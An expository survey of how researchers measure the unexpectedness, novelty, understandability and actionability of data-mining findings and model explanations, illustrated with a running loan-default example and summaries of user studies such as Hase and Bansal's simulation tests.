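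Another objection is that errors are surprising too. If a clerk had mixed up the codes for "defaulted" and "repaid" in some records, the resulting rule could easily carry 77 bits. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin accept this and recommend checking the data whenever a pattern contradicts a soft belief. Their example is a record of a car that covered 250 miles in two hours, when the user believes people drive at 50 to 80 miles per hour on American freeways. If the record is correct, the user should revise the belief, and if not, someone should correct the record. A high unexpectedness score is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't distinguish a discovery from an error in the data. Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin mention a third possibility, that the manager's intuition was once right but conditions have changed.

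A finding that confirms what the user believes can also be valuable. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin describe a department chair who wants to nominate a professor for a teaching award and first checks the latest evaluations. They are good, as expected, so the chair can make the nomination without reservations. Participants in *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, were generally less interested in explanations when a prediction matched their expectations, and one said they would not waste time on them. But another wanted to know the reasons for a predicted house price that matched their expectations, in order to defend it to a buyer who thought it was too high.

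Unexpectedness is only one reason a finding can be interesting, and the chair's finding is interesting because it is actionable. But the scores also ignore how sure the user is of a belief. Rule 1 scores 1 bit for an officer who guessed that 75% of applicants with missed payments default and for one who worked out that figure from 10,000 loans, although the first has much more to gain from the confirmation. The simplified formula used for rule 1 can't represent this difference. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin's degrees of belief can, as can the method in *AutoDiscovery*, which records a range of plausible rates instead of a single one.

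Beliefs also change as the user reads the results, so a list of beliefs recorded at the start soon goes out of date. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) examined 7,500 hypotheses that the *AutoDiscovery* system had found in five fields. The system scored every hypothesis against the language model's original beliefs, so findings that followed from earlier ones still looked new, and the search kept returning to areas it had already covered.

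De Bie's framework handles this by updating the background distribution after each pattern. Once the officer who expected 30% has seen rule 1, the program sets the expected default rate to 80% for those 100 applicants and, if the officer still expects 30% overall, to 24% for the other 900. Suppose another rule is that 40 of the 50 applicants with missed payments and long loans default. It would have carried 39 bits before the update but now carries none, so the program can show something else. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, counts this kind of interactive use among the advantages of maximum-entropy methods, though they require the user to make assumptions about the data more explicit.

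Updating assumes that the officer has read, understood and believed rule 1. If the officer only skimmed it, the program will hold back related rules that would still have been surprising.

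## Novelty: what the user did not know and could not infer

A finding is novel to a person who did not know it and could not have inferred it from what they did know. It need not contradict anything they believe. Suppose the lender finds that 45% of people who apply between midnight and 5 a.m. default. A loan officer who has never thought about application times has no belief that this contradicts, but still learns something from it. Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues (2023), in *Cube Query Interestingness*, draw the same distinction between novelty and surprise. They also cite research on recommender systems in which an item can be unexpected without being novel. For example, someone may know a film well and still not expect the system to recommend it.

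Some findings that the user has never seen still aren't novel, because the user could infer them. For example, an officer who knows rule 1 and the overall default rate could calculate the 24% default rate among applicants without missed payments, so that rate isn't novel even if the officer has never calculated it.

In machine learning, "novelty detection" usually means flagging inputs that are new to the model, as in Fisch and colleagues' work on network attacks. *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?* (2018) similarly uses "novelty" to mean how far a predicted fact differs from the facts in the training set. These facts are common sense, so few of them would be new to a human reader.

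### Whether novelty can be measured

Geng and Hamilton argued that nobody can measure novelty directly. No known data-mining system represents everything a user knows, or what the user doesn't know, so a program can't check a finding against either.

The claim about knowledge is true, but to judge whether rule 1 is novel, a program needs only what the officer knows about missed payments and default, and it can ask. Inference is a bigger obstacle, because even a complete record of the officer's knowledge would not show what the officer could infer. Someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic could in principle derive every theorem that follows from them, yet mathematicians still learn from proofs. A measure of novelty therefore has to assume some limit on the effort a user would make, and the definition doesn't give one.

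The claim about ignorance adds little to this. If the record of the officer's knowledge were complete, the officer wouldn't know any fact that was missing from it and couldn't be inferred. If the record is incomplete, a fact may be missing only because nobody wrote it down. Users can report some of what they don't know ("I don't know whether renters default more often"), but not when the question has never occurred to them. *Interactive exploration of interesting findings in the Telecommunication Network Alarm Sequence Analyzer* (Klemettinen, Mannila and Toivonen, 1999) similarly notes that it can be hard or even impossible to specify beforehand what will be interesting, because the goal is to discover previously unknown information.

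Geng and Hamilton's argument therefore implies that a program cannot be certain what is novel to a user, but it can still estimate it. The program is likely to overstate novelty if it compares findings with too small a record of the user's knowledge, and to understate it if it compares them with more than the user knows.

### Asking users, or recording what they have seen

The simplest substitute is to let users say what they already know, but this takes a lot of reading. Freitas, in *Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?*, cites a study by Tsumoto in which a search produced 29,050 rules and the user considered only 220 of them interesting or unexpected. At ten seconds per rule, reading all 29,050 would take about 80 hours.

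*Interestingness via What is Not Interesting* (Sahar, 1999) reduced the work by having users reject whole families of rules. The program shows the user a short, general rule, and if the user replies that it is true but not interesting, the program also discards the longer rules that contain it. An officer who rejected rule 1 would never see "IF the applicant missed two or more payments AND has a guarantor THEN default". This saves time, but it would hide something new from an officer who had assumed that a guarantor makes default unlikely.

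Klemettinen and colleagues let users see the findings before stating any criteria. Their system searches the alarms from a telephone network for every pattern that meets loose thresholds. In one such pattern, a link alarm and a link failure occurred within 20 seconds of each other in 1,056 cases, and a high fault rate followed within a 40-second window in 246 of them. Engineers then write templates that select or reject all patterns of a given form, and revise the templates as they learn more about the data. Four telecommunications companies had prototypes in use from 1995.

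People tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted a finding once they know it (hindsight bias), so their judgements after reading it are not entirely reliable. Asking the officer to guess the default rate before showing them the rule avoids this problem. However, an officer who is asked about applications submitted after midnight will suspect that the time matters, so the question should be mixed with others about conditions that make no difference.

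A program can avoid asking the user questions by treating whatever it has already shown them as what they know. Gkitsakis and colleagues, who study people exploring a database through a series of queries, describe several such measures. The simplest records only whether the user has seen the data before. Another is the distance between the new result and the most similar earlier one. Suppose an officer has seen default rates for two branches of 20% and 40% in one year, and 25% and 35% in another. A result of 60% and 10% for a third year is a Euclidean distance of 50 points from the first result and 43 from the second, so its score is 43.

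This score depends on the user's history, but it leaves out everything the officer learned elsewhere. If a local factory closed in the third year, the officer may remember those figures very well. In a user study, Gkitsakis and colleagues found that surprise and relevance to the user's goals seemed to matter more than novelty in making a query interesting. Later in the session, novelty became somewhat more important and surprise somewhat less.

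### Distance in a body of knowledge

Another substitute is to measure how closely a reference work connects the two halves of a rule. If the connection is remote, the reader probably hasn't made it. Basu, Mooney and colleagues (2001) tried this with WordNet, a database that links English words by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is the opposite of". Schlecht's slides on *Using Lexical Knowledge to Evaluate the Novelty of Rules Mined from Text* give the formula for the distance between two words:

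Distance = weighted length of the path between them + K × number of changes of direction

A step to a synonym counts as 0.5, a step up to a broader term or down to a narrower one as 1.5, and a step to an opposite as 2.5. K is a constant chosen to fit a sample of human ratings. If K were 1, a path that went up two steps and down one would have a length of 4.5 and one change of direction, so the distance would be 5.5. The novelty of a rule is the average distance between the words in its IF part and the words in its THEN part.

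The researchers applied this to rules from 9,000 book descriptions on Amazon. "Astronomy, science → space" scored 1.9, and "romance, love, heart → midnight" scored 9.5. Four groups of people each rated a different random sample of 25 rules from 0 (least interesting) to 10 (most interesting). One sample was used to choose K, and the other three gave these correlations:

| Test sample | Between one person and another | Between the measure and people |
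|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 0.339 |

In two of the three samples, the measure agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Schlecht calls this a success, "but not too meaningful", because people rarely agreed. People should disagree somewhat if novelty depends on what each of them knows. But the WordNet measure gives every reader the same score, so it is objective in the data miners' sense and can't capture those differences. It also can't distinguish an undiscovered connection from the absence of one. For example, romance and midnight may be far apart in WordNet because they have little to do with each other.

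Replacing WordNet with something closer to the user's own knowledge seems to help. *Web mining from competitors' websites* (Chen and Wu, 2005) measured distance in a body of background knowledge, using how often words occur together and the length of the connections between them. It also found that the measure agreed with human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. *Personalized knowledge discovery* (2006) describes a version that builds the background knowledge from documents the user already has. Its scores correlated highly with users' ratings of novelty and usefulness, and it did better than the WordNet measure and seven objective measures. Such a measure still leaves out what the user knows from experience, and it assumes the user knows the contents of documents they may not have read.

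Freitas proposed extracting background knowledge from the published literature so that experts wouldn't have to write it down. Comparing a finding with that knowledge would be a good test of whether it is new to the field, but a trainee doctor hasn't read the whole literature, so many findings that failed the test would still be new to the trainee.

### Why distance between components is a poor substitute

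Fisch and colleagues' suggestion that an informative component may strike the user as novel also relies on distance, but only from the classifier's other components. A thought experiment shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a hospital's classifier predicts kidney failure from the level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. It has three components with equal spreads:

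- Healthy patients, with normal creatinine.
- Patients with creatinine eight standard deviations above normal, whose kidneys are failing.
- Patients with creatinine only half a standard deviation above normal, who will nevertheless lose kidney function because of an inherited condition that no one has described.

The component for very high creatinine has an informativeness of 1.00, but it represents a fact found in every medical textbook. The component for the undescribed condition has an informativeness of 0.18 because it overlaps heavily with the healthy patients. Ranking by informativeness would therefore put the undescribed condition last, tied with the component for healthy patients, even though it is the discovery, and would put very high creatinine first.

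Suppose a journal publishes the discovery and every doctor in the hospital reads it. The discovery is no longer novel to them, but its informativeness is still 0.18, because neither the classifier nor the data has changed. A score that stays the same when the user learns the finding can't measure novelty, although it might correlate with novelty in some data sets.

A better version would measure the distance to the nearest component that the user has marked as known, because people can often guess what holds for a group from what they know about a similar one. The score for very high creatinine would then fall to zero once a doctor had marked it as known. The undescribed condition would still get a low score, because it is so close to the healthy group.

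### Novelty in what trained models have learned

Researchers who claim that a model has learned something new usually mean new to a field, so a rater's ignorance can make the rating wrong. A textbook fact is novel to a trainee who hasn't read the textbook, but the trainee's rating is weak evidence of whether the profession knows it. Expert raters reduce this problem. Freitas cites work by Wong and Leung in which senior doctors judged some rules to be novel, and more accurate than some junior doctors' knowledge, even though the rules had a confidence of only 40% to 60%.

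Using several raters also helps. If each of three experts is unaware of 20% of published findings, and their gaps are independent, a majority will wrongly call a published finding new about 10% of the time. The figure would be higher for experts who trained in the same place, because they probably have many of the same gaps.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested novelty without relying on raters' memories. Its method, HypotheSAEs, starts with embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, represents each embedding using only a few of many features, each of which tends to correspond to a single recognisable concept. A regression then selects the features that best predict a label, such as the party of the politician who gave a speech. For each selected feature, a language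 model compares texts where the feature is strongly active with texts where it is weakly active, and describes the difference in words. Each description is a hypothesis about what predicts the label.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* tests 20 generated hypotheses for each of three data sets: speeches in the US Congress, pairs of news headlines and restaurant reviews. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 were significant after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 24 for the best competing method. In the published version, three computational researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about speeches and headlines. By majority vote, they judged 24 of the 30 helpful and 29 interpretable, but they did not score novelty.

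To test novelty, Movva and colleagues checked whether the hypotheses still predicted the label in a regression that controlled for earlier findings. For the speeches, they controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had identified as typical of Republicans or Democrats. Of 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run, 28 remained significant. Adding all 33 raised the AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a random Republican speech as more Republican than a random Democratic one, from 0.61 to 0.74. For the headlines, they controlled for five hypotheses from a previous study, and all 15 of their own remained significant.

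This test shows that the hypotheses contain information missing from the earlier lists, but not that the information was unknown. One significant hypothesis from the run of 20 is that speeches criticising Republican leaders tend to come from Democrats, which was already well known. Another is that "I ask unanimous consent" is more typical of Republicans. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, so someone who knew that the majority handles most procedural business could have inferred this. The headline results are more persuasive. Earlier work had found that negative words attract clicks, and HypotheSAEs narrowed this down to situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment and to mentions of offensive behaviour.

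*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are particularly suited to "discovering unknown concepts" and gives this work as an example. "Unknown" means that the analyst didn't have to list the concepts in advance, and many of them may be familiar once someone names them. The method in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers specify other factors to account for when selecting features. A political scientist could use this to filter out some differences that merely reflect which party is in the majority.

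*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that HypotheSAEs also explains the labels in a data set, not the behaviour of a particular classifier. A hypothesis can be true of the speeches even if a classifier trained on them does not use the feature it describes.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn concepts extracted from a model, though the model plays games and is not a classifier. The model, AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. To filter out ideas that people already use, the researchers compared its internal representations of human games with those of its own games, and kept only the concepts that its own games accounted for better. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted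 new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

The comparison with human games tests whether a concept is new to chess, and the first set of positions tests whether it is new to the player. Neither test is conclusive, because players may know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games, and a grandmaster who misses a move may know the idea but have miscalculated. With four players, practice or easier positions could also explain some of the improvement. But the grandmasters' first attempts are better evidence than their later reports of whether the ideas were new to them, because they made those attempts before seeing the answers.

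## Understandability: reading a model, predicting it, and feeling that one understands it

A loan officer can easily read the lender's two rules because they are short and use familiar words. But neither rule covers an applicant with one missed payment and a small loan, so the officer can't predict the classifier's output for that applicant without also knowing that it labels every applicant the rules don't cover "will repay". The officer may still feel that they fully understand the classifier after reading only the two rules.

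"Understandability" can refer to how easily people read a model, how well they can work out what it does, or how strongly they feel that they understand it. Researchers measure the first by how quickly and accurately people answer questions with the model in front of them, the second with prediction tests, and the third with self-reports.

### Tables, trees and rules

The same classifier can be easy or hard to read depending on its format. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats. A decision table has a separate entry for each combination of conditions, and a binary decision tree splits the cases in two at every question. Ordinary rules test one attribute at a time, and oblique rules add several attributes together in one condition ("missed payments plus loan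 size in tens of thousands is more than 6").

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and decided whether two classifiers were equivalent. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and they voted tables the easiest to use.

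People do not always prefer tables. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite an earlier study in which people preferred trees. The way rules refer to each other also affects how easily people understand them. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people interpreted separate IF-THEN rules faster and more accurately than a chain of IF-THEN-ELSE rules. In a chain, the fifth rule applies only if the first four don't, so the reader has to check those too.

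Even within a single format, presentation has a large effect on how easy people find a model to comprehend. Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one tree was much easier to comprehend than the other. A coloured diagram scored 2.31 on average against plain text. A tree with 4 endpoints scored 1.92 against one with 10, and meaningful attribute names scored 1.54 against random ones. Drawing a tree as a coloured diagram instead of writing it as plain text may therefore improve readability as much as removing more than half of its endpoints.

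### Size and new concepts

Some evidence supports using a model's size as a measure of readability. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) reports that larger classifiers led to fewer correct answers, longer response times and less confidence in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues. In the later study with 69 people, the number of endpoints in each of 11 trees correlated at 0.97 with how difficult people found the tree on average. The largest of these trees had only 11 endpoints, so the result may not hold for trees with hundreds.

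But the time people took to answer a question depended most on how far down the tree they had to read, which the number of endpoints doesn't measure. Suppose a tree for the lender's rules starts with missed payments. The reader can stop after one question for 100 applicants but needs a second, about loan size, for the other 900, so the average is 1.9 questions per applicant. If the tree starts with loan size, the reader can stop after one question for 400 applicants, and the average falls to 1.6. Both trees have three endpoints and give the same outputs. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common and most important cases near the top, and propose measures of comprehensibility that weight each endpoint, for example by the share of cases that reach it.

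A line count also doesn't measure how many new ideas a reader has to learn. Lage and colleagues tested this with rules about the diets and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. With the rules in view, participants answered three kinds of question: what the system would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact would change the answer.

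Each extra line added about one second to the time for a correct answer, and each new concept added about six. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. For example, the lender could define "stretched" as "has missed two or more payments or has a loan above half their yearly income" and then use "stretched" in several rules. Surprisingly, participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when such combinations had names than when the rules spelled them out each time. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the work, suggests that this is partly because each definition takes up its own line, but at one second per line, that would account for only about three seconds.

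By this measure, the rules that Fisch and colleagues extract from a mixture classifier are harder to read than their length suggests, because the reader has to learn which bell curve each "low" and "high" stands for. However, every concept in the alien experiment was unfamiliar, and Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made rules faster to apply. A loan officer might well read "high debt burden" faster than the conditions that define it.

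None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why harder rules slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. Even the effect of length on time was significant in only one of the two settings (diets and medicine) after a correction for multiple tests.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) also reports that more effort did not bring better results. The explanations account for an image classifier's output by adding up scores for the concepts visible in a photograph, such as a bed or a lamp. Participants marked the concepts they could see. With 8 concepts, they recognised 71.7% of those present, and with 32 they took longer and recognised only 56.8%. But when the researchers worked out the class from the participants' marks, it matched the classifier's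 output about equally often, 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. When asked how many concepts they would like, most participants chose 8, 16 or 32. Few chose 4, the smallest option, and only 6% chose 64.

### When people prefer the longer rule

A short rule can be easy to read but unconvincing, so Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. For example, people could apply a classifier that labels every loan applicant "will repay" without making mistakes, but few lenders would accept it.

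Longer rules can be more plausible because they describe a class more fully. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but a rule that mentions only the trunk leaves out the size, the tusks and the grey skin. They tested people's preferences with 158 pairs of rules about road accidents, cities, films and mushrooms, each pairing a shorter rule with a longer one that covered roughly the same number of cases. They collected 1,002 judgements of which rule was more plausible, from people who were unlikely to know the right answer.

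The rank correlation between rule length and plausibility was close to zero for accidents (0.05) and films (−0.01), and positive for cities (0.20) and mushrooms (0.37). If people preferred simple rules, the correlation would be negative.

Some of this preference may come from misreading the word "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means both groups, so a reader might think that a rule about "European capitals and Olympic host cities" covers more cities than a rule about European capitals alone, when it covers fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions about the meaning of "and". The correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) but was still 0.28 for mushrooms. The mushroom result is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only ten pairs of rules and the analysis treats every judgement as a separate data point.

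In another version, participants also saw each film rule's confidence and the number of films it covered. They tended to prefer the rule with the higher confidence (0.24), but coverage made no clear difference (−0.08). One pair contained a rule that was correct for about 52% of 995 films and another that was correct for about 53% of 55 films. The first percentage is far more reliable, but participants seem to have given little weight to that.

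Prior knowledge can also make people prefer larger models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every attribute. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible for data about employment, a subject they were expected to know, but smaller models more comprehensible for data about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know.

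Model size is therefore a reasonable proxy for reading effort when the models share a format, use familiar terms and have to be read in full. It is a poor predictor of how many mistakes careful readers make while looking at a small model, and a worse predictor of whether they will accept the model.

### Predicting the output

Nobody can work out a large neural network's output by reading the network, so researchers test how well people can predict the output from a few explained examples. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict whether a particular change to the input would change the output. For example, a loan officer might see that a lender's network refused an applicant with three missed payments, then predict whether it would still refuse if the applicant had missed only one.

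Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both tests to compare five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME** fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input and shows the most important weights.
- **Anchor** finds a rule that almost guarantees the same output, such as "the review contains the word 'bittersweet'".
- **Prototype** shows the most similar case that the model has stored for the class.
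- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small changes to the input that leads to a different output.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part a second time with a different method and data set, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews positive or negative, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

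In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the true class and the model's output, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for altered inputs twice, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The change in accuracy between the two rounds estimates how much the explanation helped.

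Hase and Bansal built several controls into this design to avoid misleading results. They tested people on different inputs from the ones explained. LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's output, so someone who saw one for the test input could copy the answer. They also measured accuracy before people saw any explanation, because people can learn a lot from examples alone. At that point, participants already predicted about 63% of the outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes.

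The researcher also has to prevent people from scoring well by giving the true class. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, a person who knows the subject well but nothing about the classifier could predict 90% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the classifier was right on half of them, and told participants so. Someone who always gave the true class would score 50%.

Finally, participants had to answer every question. Suppose an Anchor rule applies to 5 of 20 test inputs. A person who could skip the other 15 would score 100%, but one who had to guess them would score about 63%. Without this requirement, the test would favour explanations that apply to very few cases.

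Participants studied the examples a second time before the final round of forward simulation, so extra practice could have improved their predictions too. The experiment had no control group that studied the examples twice without explanations, which would be needed to measure the effect of practice.

The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. The two middle columns split the responses by data set, and the last two split them by type of test.

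| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's for incomes (p = .014) and Prototype's in counterfactual tests (p = .032). Neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 20 comparisons, which requires a p-value of .0025 or less. The results also do not show that the other methods are useless. The 95% confidence interval for the decision-boundary method on reviews runs from about −15 to +11 points, so a substantial benefit is still possible. Participants who used Prototype were also predicting a different model from the others, because Prototype comes with its own classifier.

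Hase and Bansal also examined why explanations failed. In one counterfactual test, the original review was positive, and Anchor's explanation was that it contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't be used to predict the model's output. LIME assigned only tiny weights to the words that had changed, although changing them made the output negative. Across all methods, 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right, about what people would get by guessing. An explanation can correctly identify what is enough to produce an output without showing what would change it.

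### Other ways to test understanding

Researchers can test people's understanding of a model with tasks other than predicting its outputs. Piltaver and colleagues published a survey design in 2014 with four kinds of question about a decision tree: people classify a case, say which attribute values would have to change to put it in another class, check whether the tree supports a general statement, and find an unusual property of some cases in a class. When 69 people answered them, classifying was the easiest and finding the unusual property was the hardest. A researcher who only asked people to classify cases could therefore easily overestimate how well they understood the tree.

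Recall questions test whether people remember facts about the model, such as which attribute had the highest score, after the explanation is taken away. They are easy to mark, but people can answer them correctly from memory without understanding the model. A loan officer might remember that missed payments had the highest score without knowing whether one missed payment is enough for the model to refuse a loan. Forward simulation also relies on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported difficulty remembering what they had learned from the examples.

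Researchers can also ask people to describe the rule in their own words. Muggleton and colleagues, whose work Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss, asked people to give a meaningful name to a concept that a program had learned. For instance, someone who reads "a parent of a parent" should answer "grandparent". The answers can reveal when people predict correctly for the wrong reasons, as some participants did in Baer and colleagues' experiment with time-series charts. But people who have grasped a pattern and can't put it into words may score too low, and someone has to judge which answers are close enough.

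### Feeling that one understands

A well-known questionnaire for rating explanations is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed in 2018. It asks how far people agree with statements about an explanation, for example that it is satisfying, has enough detail and is useful for their goals. To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues used a content validity ratio, which is based on the judgements of a panel of experts:

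Content validity ratio = (experts who call the statement essential − half the panel) / half the panel

If 16 of 20 experts call a statement essential, its content validity ratio is (16 − 10)/10 = 0.6. A high ratio means experts think the statement belongs in a measure of satisfaction, but it doesn't show that satisfied people understand the model.

Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that people may not know how little they understand. According to a summary of the experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants, especially those who were not experts in the subject, felt that they understood the whole model after seeing explanations of single outputs, although these explanations were insufficient for that. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding after a test of what they had learned. The lower ratings are probably more realistic, but a hard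 test could also make people underrate what they know. Similarly, a loan officer who reads explanations for ten refusals that all mention missed payments might feel sure of how the network works until someone asks about an applicant who has never missed one.

Trust isn't a reliable sign of understanding either. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 199 people learn how an algorithm decided on university applications. Participants understood the algorithm better if the interface showed its inner workings or let them change an application and see the resulting decision. Neither the interface nor their understanding of the algorithm affected how much they trusted its decisions.

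Shymanski and colleagues tested whether ratings can distinguish an informative explanation from an empty one. They call empty explanations "placebic", a term from a psychological study in which people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Their 189 participants had to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their state pension to get the largest total payout. After each of ten practice decisions, everyone saw the best age, and two of the three groups of 63 also got an explanation. An empty explanation might be that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The informative version was that the person will live a long time and should claim later to get higher monthly payments. All participants then made decisions for ten new scenarios without help.

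| Group | Average test error, in years |
|---|---|
| Informative explanations | 2.52 |
| No explanations | 2.87 |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 |

The group with informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones (p = .0025), but not significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanations (p = .073). The group with informative explanations also earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. The bonus was zero for any choice at least four years off, so it depended more on how often people came close.

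The two groups with explanations rated their satisfaction with the AI agent almost identically. Shymanski and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether the difference was smaller than a chosen limit of half a point on a seven-point scale. The result was only just significant (p = .048). Two of the three statements in this rating were about enjoying the agent or working with it, and only one mentioned the explanations. It would not be surprising if people enjoyed both versions equally.

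The other two ratings were about how well the practice had prepared participants and how much the explanations had helped. On both, the study found neither a significant difference between the two groups nor evidence that they were equivalent. Both ratings correlated with test error, at −0.39 and −0.32, so people who did better tended to give higher ratings. But participants saw their errors after every test decision and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so they may just have been rating their own results. The correlations are also fairly weak, since even at −0.39 the ratings account for only about 15% of the variation in error.

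This experiment was about learning to make good pension decisions, and participants did not have to predict a classifier. Hase and Bansal's results are more relevant to that task. Their participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest average ratings for both data sets, but Composite did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

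Higher ratings for individual explanations were not reliably associated with correct counterfactual predictions. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Hase and Bansal stress that these results do not rule out a relationship. At the upper end of these ranges, accuracy would be roughly 20 points higher for an explanation rated 6 than for one rated 2, which would make ratings a useful signal.

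### What ratings are good for

Ratings are weak evidence that a person can predict a model, but better evidence of other things that matter in practice, such as effort. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, people's ratings of a question's difficulty correlated strongly with the time they took to answer it. Lage and colleagues also found that ratings mostly followed response times, though they caution that participants earned more per hour if they finished faster, which may have made quick tasks seem more satisfying. An officer who needs two minutes for every explanation may stop reading them, even if every answer would have been right.

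Ratings can also separate explanations when a test is too easy to do so. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compares four ways to present a model for loans or fraud: a formula that multiplies features together and three simplified rules. With all four, people correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions about how a given condition affected the prediction, but they found the simplified rules easier to understand than the formula. Preferences also varied by profession. People who worked in finance or risk chose a rule based on the direction of each feature's effect in 57% of cases, while AI researchers chose versions that add up points in 72%. A bank that chose a format by asking its data scientists could therefore pick one that its loan officers like less.

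Without asking people, it is hard to find out whether they accept an explanation. The doctors who rejected short rules in Kononenko's study could presumably have applied those rules correctly, so a simulation test would not have revealed the problem. According to a review cited by Shymanski and colleagues, satisfaction is a more useful measure for people who know the subject and the system than for lay people.

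However, people can accept a system too readily. Lage and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased doctors' trust but also made them rely on the system too much. Doctors given short explanations or none didn't over-rely on it, but trusted it less. A hospital that chose explanations by how willing doctors were to use the system could therefore choose the ones that make doctors least likely to notice its mistakes.

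## Usefulness and actionability: what the user can do with the finding

A finding is useful if it helps the user reach a goal, and actionable if the user can act on it to their advantage. Suppose a regulator asks whether a lender's classifier relies on applicants' age, and an analysis shows that it doesn't. The finding is useful because the lender can now show that it complies with the law, but it doesn't require the lender to change anything. If the analysis had shown that the classifier did rely on age, the finding would also be actionable, because the lender could retrain the classifier without using age.

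According to the University of Regina notes, there was no general way to measure actionability, only measures that depended on the application. Some researchers also use the word more loosely. Shymanski and colleagues, for instance, use "actionable" to mean that an explanation is informative.

### Independence from unexpectedness

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin argue that a finding can be actionable or unexpected without being both. A department chair who learns that a professor's latest ratings are good, as expected, can go ahead with nominating the professor for an award. In another example, the chair is surprised that only 8% of the students on a course return their evaluations, when 60% to 90% usually do, but has no influence over response rates. A finding can also be both. If students rate Professor X's teaching below the course itself, when the opposite is normal, the chair can encourage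 X to work on presentation skills.

The response-rate example is not clear-cut, because the chair can't make students respond but can give these evaluations less weight when deciding on a promotion, since 8% of a class may not be representative. Whoever runs the evaluations could also make them easier to submit. To judge whether a finding is actionable, a program would therefore need information about both what the user wants and which decisions the user controls.

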